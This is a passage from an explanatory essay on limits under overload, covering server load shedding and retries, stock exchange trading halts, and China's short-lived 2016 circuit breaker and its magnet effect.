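Load shedding puts the limit on the server instead. An overloaded server refuses some requests immediately so that it can answer the rest in time. Suppose refusing a request takes a tenth of the work of answering it. With 2,100 attempts arriving each second, the server can answer about 880 and refuse the other 1,220. Only 700 of the attempts are new requests, so the server gradually catches up.

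If refusing a request took half as much work as answering it, refusing all 2,100 attempts would exceed the server's capacity, and it would answer nobody. Engineers therefore try to refuse requests as early and with as little work as possible. They also have to decide whom to refuse. A shop might turn away people who are browsing so that others can pay, even though the browsers are real customers too.

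A refusal can correct a client's false assumption that its request was lost, because it shows that the request arrived and that the server is busy. A well-designed client will then wait before trying again. But neither the refusal nor the wait corrects the company's estimate of demand if its managers count every attempt, including retries, instead of counting each request once.

### Stopping a market

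A trading halt is a limit that applies to everyone at once. During the pause, no new trades can move the price, and investors have time to find out whether something outside the market explains the fall. In May 2010, the price recovered after a pause of only five seconds, though buyers had also begun to return.

Trading halts don't generally make markets calmer afterwards. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) compared halts in individual shares with similar price movements that had not led to a halt. On the first full trading day after a halt, volume was 230% higher than after the similar price movements, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours. Exchanges often halt a share because important news is coming, so the news may explain some of the difference, but part of it remained after adjusting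 for media coverage.

Market-wide trading halts in the United States have a better reputation. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, 7% falls in the S&P 500 triggered 15-minute halts on four days. The index never fell by 13%, which would have triggered a second halt. A working group of exchanges and investment firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. But the group had no comparable days without halts, and the pauses did not persuade investors that prices had fallen enough. After the halt on 16 March, the index kept falling and closed 12% down.

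### China's four-day circuit breaker

At the start of 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker, an automatic halt to trading across the whole stock market. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 index of large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day.

On 4 January, the first day of trading under the new rule, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, triggering a pause. A few minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7%. On 7 January, the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and investors could trade for only about a quarter of an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

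The regulator blamed a magnet effect, in which the threshold attracts the price. An investor who fears that the market is about to close has a reason to sell at once, and each sale brings the closure nearer. The circuit breaker had therefore created its own feedback loop. Interpreting the price more carefully would not have helped investors escape it, because their fear of being locked in was self-fulfilling rather than mistaken.

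The two thresholds were also close together. After the 5% pause, a further fall of about 2% was enough to close the market. After a 7% pause in the United States, prices have to fall by another 14% to reach the 20% threshold that ends trading for the day. American exchanges had learned this in October 1997, when a 350-point fall in the Dow Jones index paused trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the index took less than half an hour to reach the 550-point limit that closed the market. The exchanges widened their thresholds the following year.

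*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), a study in the Journal of Finance, derives the magnet effect from a mathematical model of trading and reports supporting evidence from market data. As the price approaches the threshold, it becomes more volatile, which makes a halt more likely. In the model, a halt tends to help overall when much of the trading comes from irrational speculation, and to do harm when investors mainly need to trade to share risks. A halt is easier to justify if false beliefs are driving the market, but a regulator has to set the thresholds long before it can know whether they are.

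Chinese shares were falling not only because of the circuit breaker but also because the currency was weakening and a temporary ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The index rose by about 2% on the first day without the rule, which fits the regulator's explanation, but by the end of January it was roughly 10% below its level when the rule was suspended. Investors still had their reasons to sell, and neither the halts nor their removal had given them any evidence that those reasons were wrong.
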